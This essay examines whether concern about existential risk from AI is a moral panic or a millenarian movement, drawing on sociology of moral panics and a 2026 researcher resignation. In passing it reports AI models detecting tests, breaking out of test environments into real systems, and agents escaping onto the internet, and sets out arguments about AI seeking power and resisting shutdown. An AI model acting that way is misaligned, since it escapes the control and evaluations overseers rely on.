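# Is concern about existential risk from AI a moral panic or a millenarian movement?

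## What is being compared, and the three claims in the comparison

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Concern about existential risk from AI is the view that AI poses such a risk, and that the risk is large enough to demand action now. Critics often liken this concern to a moral panic or a millenarian movement. A moral panic is a wave of public alarm that exceeds what the threat warrants. Members of a millenarian movement expect the world as they know it to end soon. Scholars of religion were making the millenarian comparison by 2008. In September 2026, a resignation at an AI company brought both comparisons into American national politics.

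### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, on 8 September 2026. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, he wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outdoes people at nearly every intellectual task. It would be self-improving if it did the research that produced its successors. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

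The line that drew most attention was Coxon's claim that his colleagues, the people building AI, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He added that this was not a marketing stunt. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reported that Coxon quit after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI.

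Several colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were in general more concerned. There is no agreed method for producing figures like Hubinger's, but they do confirm Coxon's narrower point that some of the people who build AI believe this and will say so under their own names. That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the call.

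Hostile replies came just as quickly. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the affair a "psy op". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quoted his remark alongside a conservative researcher's claim that a well-funded publicity operation was behind the affair. On Monday 14 September, President Trump posted that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" was at work against AI and data centres, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The same day, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) attacked the warnings from the left as "millenarian narratives" that let executives avoid talking about harm already done.

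In the week of 24 September, a memo by a Trump political adviser was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained the memo, reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that it was an attempt to portray effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety research, as fringe and cultish.

### What people fear, and who fears it

Two routes to catastrophe dominate the discussion, and Coxon's posts were mainly about one of them, loss of control. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on chosen tasks, but a system can score well and still have aims that nobody chose. Misalignment means an AI system's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers did not intend.

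Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but the fear is about systems that plan better than people do. Such a system would achieve almost any aim better by staying switched on and gathering money, computing power and influence, and people trying to stop it would be obstacles. The argument does not assume malice. The Observer's *The doomsday mirage* (2026) quotes Musk describing an AI that would wipe people out "as a matter of course" because they stood between it and its goal. Tests are meant to catch misalignment early, but Coxon told Mills that models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes a passed test less reassuring.

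Catastrophic misuse can happen without misalignment, when a user asks an AI for help with something terrible, such as making a pathogen deadlier than any found in nature, and the AI complies. Some writers also include a small group using AI to seize power permanently. Even if everyone survived, this would count as an existential risk if it drastically and permanently diminished humanity's future.

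Some evidence on loss of control came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The summer incidents clearly show systems using means their developers did not intend, but they fall far short of the later steps of the argument, in which a system outmatches every attempt to correct it. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* took the incidents as grounds for tighter oversight, not panic.

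The people who voice the concern are a varied group. The best-known researcher among them is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The wider profession is less alarmed than Coxon but still worried. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That wording includes outcomes that people would survive, so the result doesn't show that half the field sees at least a 10 percent chance of everyone dying.

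The heads of AI laboratories have said similar things for years. In 2023 the chief executives of the major AI companies and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Amodei has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which is vaguer than extinction. Campaigners are blunter, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research and advocacy group, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's posts by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

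Much of the argument developed in two relatively small communities. The rationalist community is an internet subculture, about twenty-five years old, whose members try to reason more clearly than people usually do. Many of them now work in AI laboratories and safety organisations. Effective altruism, a movement founded by the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, urges donors to use data and reason to do the most good they can. According to Fortune (2025), this approach led some members to longtermism, the idea that preventing existential risks should come before short-term causes.

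People who compare existential-risk concern to religion usually have these two communities in mind, but neither community is the same as the group of people who hold that concern. Most of the academics in the 2024 survey don't work for an AI company, and nothing in the survey indicates that they are rationalists. Amodei insists that he is not an effective altruist. Extending what is true of a gathering of rationalists in Berkeley to Hinton requires a further argument.

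### Moral panic and millenarianism

A moral panic is widespread alarm, out of proportion to the actual danger, about a supposed threat to a society's values or safety. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term standard in 1972 with a study of the British outcry over mods and rockers, two youth groups that had fought at seaside resorts. Sociologists call the people blamed for the threat "folk devils" and those who campaign to have it recognised and controlled "moral entrepreneurs".

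Millenarianism is belief in an imminent, total and collective transformation of the world, often through catastrophe. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but scholars also apply it to movements in other religions and to secular ones.

A moral panic is by definition disproportionate, meaning that the reaction exceeds what the real size of the harm would justify. Anyone who calls existential-risk concern a moral panic is therefore taking a position on how dangerous AI is, and needs to argue for it. "Millenarian" describes the structure of a belief, so a person could apply it to existential-risk concern without any opinion on whether AI will kill anyone. In heated exchanges critics tend to use the two words interchangeably, which makes it easy to overlook the missing argument about the danger.

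### Who has made the comparison

The religious parallel began with writers who were mostly hopeful about intelligent machines. In 2008 Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued that popular books by roboticists and AI researchers repeated the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a perfect world replaces a troubled one and those who enter it receive new bodies. People concerned about existential risk also expect a sudden break in history, but they fear it.

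Investors took up the comparison in 2023, after chatbots had made AI a subject of everyday conversation. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the alarm a moral panic and likened its more committed believers to a millenarian cult. Critics of the industry also took up the comparison that year. *P(doom)* (Mathur 2026) explains that the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of overlapping philosophies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They apply the label both to people who long for superintelligence and to people who dread it, because, Torres and Gebru argue, both groups draw on the same traditions.

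By January 2026, some people concerned about AI risk were making the comparison too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned against treating AI risks "in a quasi-religious way" and complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. Amodei thinks the danger is real but that this language invited a backlash.

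Many of these comparisons appeared in quick succession after Coxon's resignation. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) described an "extinction fantasy" that distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), a long and hostile history of the rationalists, used chapter titles such as "The prophet" and dwelt on the community's winter ceremony, one of several religious resemblances that critics cite. In October, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* referred to "the current panic" and blamed the AI industry for imposing the story. In November, d'Ancona's *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (2026) applied the word "cult" to the company and also argued that its trillion-dollar stock-market listing and the speed of the technology were bringing an AI apocalypse closer.

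These critics make the same comparison but hold incompatible views about what the warnings are for and how dangerous AI is. Trump wants more data centres and thinks regulation would benefit China, while Lennard counts data centres among the real harms. Jacobin regards the warnings as a way of selling AI to investors, but Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, allowed that Coxon's "doomerism seems heartfelt" and blamed an organised ideological network for the publicity. Days after the "psy op" remark, Musk was among the executives calling for a slowdown. Given these disagreements, we can learn little about the comparison's merits from the number of people who make it.

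### Resemblance, credibility and conduct

The comparison causes trouble partly because it makes three claims at once. People who say "cult" usually mean that the movement looks like one, that its beliefs are crazy, and that those beliefs are dangerous. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company made the last two claims about effective altruists, telling Curi and Caputo, "What they believe is crazy. And it's dangerous."

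The *resemblance* claim is that existential-risk concern looks like a moral panic or a religion. It is a claim about how people behave, which one can check against what sociologists and historians have found elsewhere. The *credibility* claim is that the concern is therefore less likely to be true. This depends on a link between how a belief looks and whether it is true, which the resemblance alone does not establish. The *conduct* claim is that people who hold the concern are more likely to do harm, for example through violence or abuse within their own groups. The evidence for this claim is what such groups have done.

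Climate change is a good case for telling the three claims apart. President Trump likened fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change, which he has dismissed despite the scientific evidence, as RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) noted. In August 2019, mourners in Iceland climbed a mountain to hold a funeral for Okjökull, a glacier lost to warming. They made speeches and left a plaque addressed to the future. A sociologist of religion would recognise the scene, so the resemblance claim holds. But the glacier had still melted, the thermometer readings that explain why would be the same if nobody had mourned, and the funeral harmed no one.

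A forecast can also fail without resembling religion. In 2012 Peter Wadhams, a sea ice specialist at Cambridge, predicted that the Arctic would lose its summer ice by 2015 or 2016. He based the prediction on measurements of thinning ice and had no religious following, but he was wrong. People can act harmfully without taking part in rituals or being mistaken about the facts. Someone who accepts only the published climate science and belongs to no group can still decide to blow up a pipeline.

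## Does the concern meet the tests for a moral panic?

In half a century of debate, sociologists have developed a list of criteria for distinguishing a moral panic from ordinary public worry. Concern about existential risk from AI meets some of these criteria and fails others. The most important one, disproportion, is also the hardest to apply.

### Cohen's account of the Mods and Rockers

In 1964, Mods and Rockers fought at Clacton and other English resorts. Newspapers, courts and politicians treated the fights as a threat to society, though they look innocuous now. Stanley Cohen studied that reaction for his doctorate and developed the research into his book, *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*.

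Cohen worked from labelling theory, which holds that an act is deviant only because other people call it so, and that a person given the label may grow into it. On this theory, the Mods and Rockers should have become the warring factions that newspapers described. Chas Critcher recounts in *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008) that this effect proved hard to demonstrate, but that the reaction showed a clear pattern.

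Cohen describes a rough sequence. A condition, an episode or a group of people emerges as a threat to society's values and interests, and the mass media present it in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians speak out in defence of morality, accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions, and the authorities respond with new or existing measures. Then the condition disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Cohen didn't think this sequence was inevitable. Some panics survive only in folklore, but others change the law, as when legislators responded to the seaside fights by toughening a drugs bill already under way and introducing a measure on criminal damage.

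Cohen identified four sets of agents in a moral panic. The media matter most, especially early on, when reporters exaggerate what happened, predict worse to come and turn a word such as "Mod" into a symbol of menace. He attributed this to the normal routine of making news, not to a conspiracy. Moral entrepreneurs campaign for action. The "control culture" of police, courts and politicians becomes alert to the slightest evidence of deviance and asks for tougher measures. These three all claim to act for the fourth set, the public, although the people Cohen talked to both accepted and doubted the press's images.

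Cohen also asked why these particular youths had caused such alarm. He suggested that adults in the 1960s had mixed feelings about Britain's new affluence, and that the Mods and Rockers seemed to be rejecting what adults believed in. People were reacting to what the youths stood for as well as to the fights.

### From a description to a list of criteria

In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda gave five criteria for recognising a moral panic. *Concern* is heightened worry about a group's behaviour, which shows up in opinion polls, media coverage and lobbying. *Hostility* means people treat the group as an enemy of respectable society, which makes its members folk devils. *Consensus* is at least some agreement, across society or a sizeable part of it, that the threat is real and that the group is causing it. *Disproportion* is worry in excess of the actual harm. *Volatility*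 means the panic erupts suddenly and soon subsides.

The American alarm about missing children shows how these tests work together. After a stranger abducted and murdered a boy named Adam Walsh in Florida in 1981, campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children disappeared or were abducted each year. Congress passed laws on the subject in 1982 and 1984. In 1985 journalists began to attack the inflated claims, and attention declined.

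David Garland, in *On the concept of moral panic* (2008), thought the list left out two essential parts of Cohen's idea. The first is a moral dimension, in which the people who react believe that established values are in danger and do some soul-searching about it. The second is the sense that the conduct is a symptom of a wider decline. Garland's example is a spate of fatal shootings in London in early 2007. Alan Duncan, an opposition politician, responded that Britain needed to be "recivilized", and went on to complain about obesity, cocaine, burglary and children's allergies. Tony Blair, the prime minister, urged people not to treat the killings as a metaphor for the state of the country.

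### Concern, and the search for a folk devil

Existential-risk concern easily meets the criterion of concern, as the response to Coxon's posts showed. General unease about AI was widespread well before September 2026. In polls by the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and was 50 percent in 2025. But Pew's question covers jobs, schools and much else, so it doesn't measure how many people fear extinction.

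Hostility is harder to find, because it is not obvious who the folk devil would be. Without one, the concern may not be a moral panic. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, wrote that he found it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, and that having one distinguishes a panic from the reaction to a flood or an earthquake.

People fear the AI system itself, but it makes a poor folk devil. Folk devils are members of a society who break its rules, and nobody accuses a misaligned system of becoming immoral. On Garland's account, other people also project their own guilt and mixed feelings onto folk devils.

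The executives and engineers who build AI are better candidates for folk devils, since Coxon accused their companies of gambling with everyone's lives. Sociologists disagree about whether people so powerful can be folk devils. *The Idea of Moral Panic*, by David, Rohloff and colleagues, describes the same dispute after the 2008 banking crisis. Cohen was willing to include corporate criminals, but Critcher replied that bankers are too firmly embedded in the existing order for anyone to cast them as folk devils for long. Even on Cohen's broader view, the AI case is unusual because some of the accused have joined in the warnings. Amodei and Altman run two of the companies, and both called for slower development.

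Much of the hostility in 2026, including Trump's post and the White House memo about effective altruists, was aimed at the people raising the alarm. A small community with unusual habits fits the description of a folk devil better than a trillion-dollar company does. But the backlash would have to meet the other criteria too to count as a moral panic.

Some sociologists now doubt that a moral panic needs a folk devil. David and colleagues discuss research on Swedish newspapers, which covered benefit fraud in intense waves but wrote mainly about institutions and costs to the state, and rarely about individual cheats. They add that people may find it hard to tell whether to feel enraged or ashamed about climate change. If a folk devil is optional, existential-risk concern no longer fails the test by lacking one, but moral panics also become harder to distinguish from other public alarms.

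### Consensus and volatility

In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), Stuart Hall and his colleagues described a British alarm about mugging in which police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors seemed to talk "with one voice". There is no such agreement about existential risk from AI. Trump and Sanders are on opposite sides, and so are Hinton and Andreessen. Goode and Ben-Yehuda require agreement only within one segment of society. AI safety researchers might meet that test, but so would the members of almost any political cause.

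Garland argued that consensual panics had become rare since the 1960s because there were more media outlets, more experts ready to contest alarming claims, and more targets who could answer back. The result is often a culture war, in which groups of comparable strength fight over whose way of life deserves respect. The dispute over AI is closer to a culture war than to what happened at Clacton, because many people in the autumn of 2026 took sides partly according to what they thought of Silicon Valley, Trump or effective altruists.

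As for volatility, the mugging panic lasted thirteen months, whereas alarm about AI and extinction was already loud in 2023, when the heads of the major companies signed their one-sentence statement, and was louder three years later. Pew's figures barely moved between 2023 and 2025. Media attention has been much more volatile than opinion, with surges in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026.

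The persistence of the concern counts modestly against calling it a moral panic. A critic could count the two surges as two panics, since Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow for an issue that returns, and Garland notes that drug panics have tended to build on one another. But the first surge came after chatbots reached the general public, and the second came weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer's break-outs. Attention would be expected to rise after such news whether the public was sensible or panicking.

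### The moral dimension

Garland distinguishes moral panics from reactions to global warming, nuclear accidents or biological hazards. In a moral panic people disapprove of a threat to their values, whereas in these other cases they fear material harm and are uncertain how large it is. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar made the distinction sharply in 2001. He argued that moral panics usually concern the moral failings of dispossessed groups, and that powerful people steer them. Disputes about risk involve many competing interests and scientific claims that are hard to settle. By that standard, the fear that AI will kill everyone is a response to a hazard rather than a moral panic.

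Other sociologists think Ungar exaggerated the contrast. Garland himself observes that debates about physical risks often end with people questioning the morality of how others live. The AI debate has some of this, since people who say developers are "gambling with our lives" are making an accusation as well as a forecast. But the argument about misalignment would be just as strong if every developer were a thoroughly good person.

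Several other fears about AI fit the classic pattern much better. Critcher found that threats to children, or from young people, had become pervasive themes in moral panics. Alarm about teenagers confiding in chatbots, or using them to cheat at school, centres on a recognisable group and a set of values under threat. A sociologist could study that alarm as a moral panic without taking a view on extinction risk.

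### How critics make the charge

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) is the best-known version of the argument. He wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, a "social contagion" that convinces people the technology will destroy the world or society. He cited Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new inventions, as evidence. He thought both sincere reformers ("Baptists") and people hoping to profit from regulation ("Bootleggers") were exploiting the panic over AI.

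Andreessen also conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so the existence of a panic does not mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". People who repeat his argument often leave out this concession. He complained that a panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until serious problems become harder to confront.

After that concession he needed a separate argument that AI will not kill everyone. He wrote that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, that it has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He added that the warnings are unscientific because nobody has said what would falsify them. His whole case depends on this separate argument. If AI systems cannot pursue aims of their own, the danger of losing control of them disappears, regardless of what people once said about electric lighting.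 But the argument about misalignment requires a machine, alive or not, that selects effective means to an end, and the systems that broke out in the summer of 2026 were doing that.

In his published annotations to Andreessen's essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a new technology and, if so, where those people were in the Pessimists Archive. The question is fair, because a collection of only mistaken alarms cannot show how often alarms are mistaken. Jacobs himself saw no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he thought Andreessen had called his opponents names without answering them.

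A second group of critics calls the concern a "technopanic", a moral panic about a new technology. The media scholar Alice Marwick used the word in 2008 for the alarm about sexual predators on MySpace, an early social network. Critics who apply it to AI mainly accuse journalists. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complains that headlines about "psycho" chatbots were funny while they stayed in the tabloids, but that prestigious newspapers then took up the same scaremongering. The coverage it describes closely matches Cohen's account of the press, including the exaggeration and the menacing symbol. The charge is much weaker against researchers like Hinton, whose knowledge of AI does not come from the press.

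Others turn the technopanic argument into a historical rule. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Its examples include a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine and predictions from the early 1970s that the Earth could not sustain four billion people, about half its present population. These forecasts failed, but a list of failures raises the same question that Jacobs put to Andreessen.

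Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of Western fears about human extinction, offered a more careful version in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024). He describes "extinction panics" as short, intense periods of pessimism about humanity's future that tend to follow rapid change in science, technology and geopolitics. His main parallel is the 1920s. Winston Churchill warned in 1924 that mankind now had the tools to exterminate itself, and H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expressed similar fears. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificially intelligent robots wipe out humanity. Harper suggests that such panics occur largely among elites who worry about keeping their privileges as society changes.

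Harper says that the resemblance to earlier fears does not make today's fears baseless. He calls for well-funded government programmes and international cooperation on AI and other existential risks. In his view, concern about extinction becomes a panic when people are convinced that humanity is too vicious or too greedy to save itself, which leaves no reason to try. Much existential-risk concern does not fit that definition. Sanders wants a pause, Amodei wants slower development, and Yudkowsky and Soares warn in their book's title about what will happen *if* anyone builds superintelligence. Efforts to draft legislation also suggest that the people behind them have not given up.

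His chosen decade also makes it hard to treat "panic" as meaning "false alarm". In the 1924 essay, Churchill wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might blast a whole township. Twenty-one years later, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Humanity survived, as Harper stresses, but Churchill was right to expect a terrible new kind of weapon.

### How would anyone measure disproportion?

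Most of the criteria could also describe a sensible reaction to a real danger. The history blog Points argues this about Goode and Ben-Yehuda's list, because concern, consensus and volatility describe how an episode unfolds. It argues that a moral panic also requires a response that is demonstrably wrong about its subject.

The criminologist P. J. Waddington attacked this part of the theory in 1986, targeting *Policing the Crisis*. In that book, Hall and his colleagues had argued that the reaction to mugging in 1972 and 1973 was out of all proportion to the threat. They relied partly on crime statistics, which the teaching site Sociology Twynham (2014) reports. Assault with intent to rob, the nearest legal category to mugging, rose by an average of 33.4 percent a year between 1955 and 1965, but by only 14 percent a year between 1965 and 1972. The crime was growing more slowly when the panic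 began, so its growth could not explain the panic.

Waddington replied that this confuses the rate of change with the amount of change, since a smaller percentage rise can add more victims. To use invented numbers, a rise of a third on 300 robberies adds 100 victims, while a rise of 14 percent on 3,000 adds 420. He concluded that the evidence supported the opposite of Hall's argument.

His other objection would stand even if the statistics had been perfect. Hall and his colleagues contrasted the panic with a "sober, realistic appraisal" of the crime, but they gave no standard for telling the two apart, such as how much alarm a given number of robberies should cause. Without one, "disproportionate" may mean only that the sociologist is less worried than the public.

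Garland answers that part of the question is factual. Researchers can count offences, measure damage and even estimate the size of a risk. But they can't use those figures to settle how much outrage a violent robbery deserves, and people will go on disagreeing about that.

Goode's 2008 reply was more combative. He pointed out that critics of the concept contradict themselves. They say that concern and harm cannot be compared, but they compare the two when they call the public's concern in a particular case a rational response to a real danger.

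He took the American alarm about LSD in the 1960s as his test case. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey commission on narcotics called the drug the greatest threat facing the country, more dangerous than the Vietnam war. In 1967 *Science* published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes. The press publicized it widely but gave far less attention to a detailed refutation in 1971. Stories that six young men on LSD had gone blind from staring at the sun were false. Alcohol does irrefutable harm to unborn children, but it provoked no comparable outcry in those years.

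Goode's reply works for LSD. People had been taking the drug for years, so researchers could examine users, check the stories and compare its harms with those of other drugs. The reply is harder to apply to a harm that lies in the future and would happen only once.

### Applying the signs of disproportion to AI

Goode and Ben-Yehuda offered several signs of disproportion, which are the closest the theory comes to the standard Waddington asked for. One is that campaigners exaggerate the figures. A clear instance came in 2023, when the technology critic Tristan Harris was publicising a claim that half of AI researchers saw a 10 percent chance of extinction. According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, the survey behind it went to 4,271 experts, and only about 3 percent of them answered that question. Roughly 150 replies are too few to represent the profession,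 but the much larger survey of 2024 produced a similar result. With looser wording, the claim has held up rather better than the missing-children figure, which lost its credibility when journalists looked into it.

Another sign of a moral panic is that the threat is invented. The comparison with LSD does not hold here, because the companies themselves disclosed the break-outs of summer 2026. Critics can reasonably say that people read too much into the incidents, but not that the incidents were only rumours.

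Another sign of disproportion is that people ignore other harms that are as bad or worse. Lennard's complaint that talk of doom distracts from existing harms is an example of this argument. Researchers could compare the injuries caused by LSD with those caused by alcohol. But comparing the harm AI is doing now with possible extinction requires knowing how probable extinction is, and the two sides disagree about that.

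Goode and Ben-Yehuda also look for a jump in attention without matching growth in the problem. Attention jumped in September 2026, but the problem had grown too, though by how much is open to dispute. AI systems had become far more capable since 2023, and some had broken into real computer systems.

In his 2008 article, Goode added other clues, such as overheated language and bills that would suspend ordinary constitutional guarantees. His list of warning words includes "unprecedented" and "terrifying", which people who fear AI use freely, but they would presumably do so even if their fears were justified. Strong language is good evidence of a panic only where a proportionate response would be calm, and people who believe that everyone may soon die are unlikely to be calm. Goode wrote only that clues like these make a panic possible or likely.

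Whether scholars judge a fear to be disproportionate can depend on when they judge it, as the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows. Garland thought that the American reaction met all of the criteria for a moral panic, including his own two. But several experts on moral panics, Goode among them, declined to use the term when a journalist interviewed them six months after the attacks. Garland attributes this mainly to tact towards the victims, but also to uncertainty about how likely further attacks were. A few years later, once fears had receded, some scholars did call the reaction a moral panic. Anyone judging the concern about AI faces similar uncertainty, because nobody yet knows how likely an existential catastrophe is.

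### Good panics and the argument over climate change

Cohen grew uncomfortable with the assumption that public alarm is always foolish. In the 2002 edition of his book, he raised the possibility of "good" moral panics. In *Whose side were we on*, Cohen (2011) argued that the concept is thoroughly normative. He wrote that moral panics can be good or bad, that the ones sociologists study are always bad, and that anyone who studies them has to take sides. The good panics he had in mind were about torture, genocide, corporate crime and environmental damage, to which he thought the public often reacts too little. David and colleagues report that Critcher considers a "good moral panic" a contradiction in terms.

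Climate change became a test case for this dispute. Amanda Rohloff's *Climate Change, Moral Panic, and Civilization* (2012) compared the concern about warming with five other cases of moral panic. She argued that understanding how climate change became a social problem requires studying how short campaigns interact with slow changes in how people treat nature. Maria Laura Ruiu's *Moral Panics and Newspaper Reporting in Britain* (2019) applied the framework to 958 British news articles from 1988 to 2016 and connected the reporting with think tanks' strategies for denying the problem. Brisman and South's *New "Folk Devils," Denials and Climate Change* (2015) applied Cohen's vocabulary to the organised efforts of climate contrarians.

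Scholars have therefore used the same ideas to examine both the alarm about warming and the resistance to it. They had to rely on climatologists to learn whether the planet was warming, because those ideas could not show it.

Philip Jenkins, who had written several books about moral panics, set out to debunk the alarm about child pornography on the internet, expecting to find that such material was rare. He found a great deal of it, and his 2001 book became an attempt to raise public concern. His expertise in moral panics had led him to the wrong guess, and he corrected it by examining the problem itself.

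Calling concern about existential risk a "good panic" doesn't avoid this problem. If a moral panic is excessive by definition, alarm in proportion to the danger isn't one, however loud it becomes. If the definition doesn't require excess, calling the concern a moral panic is no longer a criticism of it.

### One safety rule at three levels of risk

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would make AI developers test their most powerful models for much longer before releasing them, at a total cost to the economy of $2 trillion. Suppose also that the rule would remove one tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive. The expected number of lives saved is one tenth of eight billion, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe. Dividing $2 trillion by that number gives the cost per life saved.

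| Chance of catastrophe without the rule | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80,000 | $25 million |
| 1% | 8 million | $250,000 |
| 10% | 80 million | $25,000 |

American regulators usually consider a safety measure worth its cost at up to roughly $13 million per life saved. The rule meets that standard if the chance of catastrophe is at least just under 0.02 percent. If the chance is 0.01 percent, the rule costs almost twice the limit, and a critic could fairly call it an overreaction. At 1 percent it costs about a fiftieth of the limit, and at 10 percent about a five-hundredth.

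The rule is the same in every row, and so are the speeches, headlines and frightened voters that might have produced it. A sociologist could record all of these in detail and still not know which row described the real world. "Panic" is a fair word for the campaign behind the rule only if the true figure is one of the low ones near the top of the table, so a critic who uses the word is already assuming a low estimate. Likewise, anyone who accuses the rule's opponents of "denial", Cohen's term for the opposite failing, is assuming a higher one.

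A high estimate of the risk does not justify every precaution either. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 percent and longer testing removed only a thousandth of that risk, the cost per life saved would rise back to $25 million. Someone who takes the danger seriously could then still be right to call the testing rule an overreaction.

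## Who gains from the fear, and who gains from calling it panic

Many critics who call the fear of AI a panic accuse the AI industry of cultivating it for profit. People who take the danger seriously accuse investors who dismiss it of having a financial motive too, since those investors stand to lose money if governments regulate AI.

### The case against the industry

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the alarm about AI inverts Cohen's model. In a classic moral panic, editors, bishops and politicians condemn people with little power to answer back. In the AI case, they write, the main people warning of catastrophe are the chief executives, chief scientists and major investors of the companies that build the systems. They add that the object of fear has changed from youths on a beach to an imaginary, "hyper-capable" version of commercial software.

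A company might frighten the public about its own product because the fear works as marketing. Saying that a technology could destroy civilisation implies that it is immensely powerful, which attracts investors. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the executives who give these warnings also ask for huge amounts of capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build faster than China.

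Fear could also help the leading companies through regulation. Licences and expensive compliance procedures burden a start-up more than a trillion-dollar company, so a frightened government might end up protecting the leaders from competition. Luccioni and LaCroix accept that this depends on how the rules are written.

Their last argument is about the word "AI", which people use for chatbots, programs that read breast scans and machines that nobody has built. They say that talking about all of these as one agent with its own tendencies hides who made the decisions. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet and into datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" agents presented a company's security failure as a quirk of the technology, when ordinary cybersecurity and product safety law could have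 dealt with it. They think protesters who carry pictures of killer robots make the same mistake and unintentionally support the companies' sales pitch.

Their point about responsibility is good, but it applies equally if the danger is real. OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do, whether its next system turns out harmless or lethal. Coxon would presumably agree, since he accused two companies by name.

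Luccioni and LaCroix also draw on Stuart Hall's study of the mugging panic. Hall and his colleagues argued that Britain was in a deep economic and political crisis in the early 1970s, and that alarm about street robbery helped the state win support for tougher policing. On this view, a panic can serve people in power even if nobody planned it. Luccioni and LaCroix think existential-risk concern does something similar, because people argue about whether a future system will escape human control instead of about strained electricity grids, working conditions or copied artwork. The proposed remedy is better engineering, which leaves the decisions to industry insiders.

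The science writer Adam Becker makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes his claim that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. Both make the technology seem all-powerful and inevitable. Becker includes Yudkowsky and Soares, although they want to stop the companies from building superintelligence. The article adds the example of a Super Bowl advertisement in which Amazon's Alexa+ assistant kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways, which Amazon evidently thought would help sell the product.

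### Does alarm sell AI?

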